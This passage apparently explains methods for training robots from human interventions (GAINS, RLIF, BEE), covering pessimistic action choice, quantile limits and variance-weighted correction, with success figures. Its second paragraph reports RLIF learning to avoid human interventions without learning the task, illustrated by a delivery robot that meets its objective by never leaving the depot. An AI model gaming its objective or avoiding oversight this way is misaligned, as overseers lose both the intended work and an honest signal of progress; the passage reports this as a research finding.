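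In a simulated task of pushing three boxes into place, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time, well ahead of four other methods. Sampling actions without the pessimistic choice reduced success by 13.4 per cent and added an average of 28 safety violations over training. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90 per cent success within an hour. In the simulations, humans chose when to intervene but trained programs supplied the corrections, so those results mainly test how well GAINS handles inconsistently timed interventions.

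Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method, RLIF, in its original form, which learns only from interventions. It kept pace for about 3,000 steps and then rapidly got worse, because it learned to avoid interventions without learning the task. For example, a delivery robot trained this way could meet its training objective perfectly by never leaving the depot.

GAINS uses CVaR, under a different name, to choose actions pessimistically. With accurate estimates and no interventions, the blind crossing would score −0.2 at the 50% level and 2.7 at the 70% level, so the robot would take the detour at 50% and cross at 70%. But GAINS uses only 25 evenly spaced quantiles, which are too few to capture a 1% crash risk, so the robot would cross at either level. The variation that GAINS handles well comes from frequent interventions, which are much easier to learn from than rare disasters.

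Operators can also be consistent about one part of an action and vary in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, train a model to predict both the human's correction and its variance in each dimension of the action. The policy then pays for departing from the predicted correction in proportion to

(departure)² / variance.

If operators always stop a robot within about 10 cm of the same point, a departure of 20 cm scores 4. If their stopping points vary by about 50 cm, the same departure scores 0.16, and the policy is freer to pursue reward. On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91.2 per cent success, against 57.5 per cent for RLT, a method that stores corrections without modelling their consistency. Humans intervened less with BEE on all three real tasks, though slightly more in the simulation.

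The correction model learns only from corrections. If one operator at the crossing always stops the robot and another lets it go, all the model's examples would come from the first, so the policy would follow the cautious operator.
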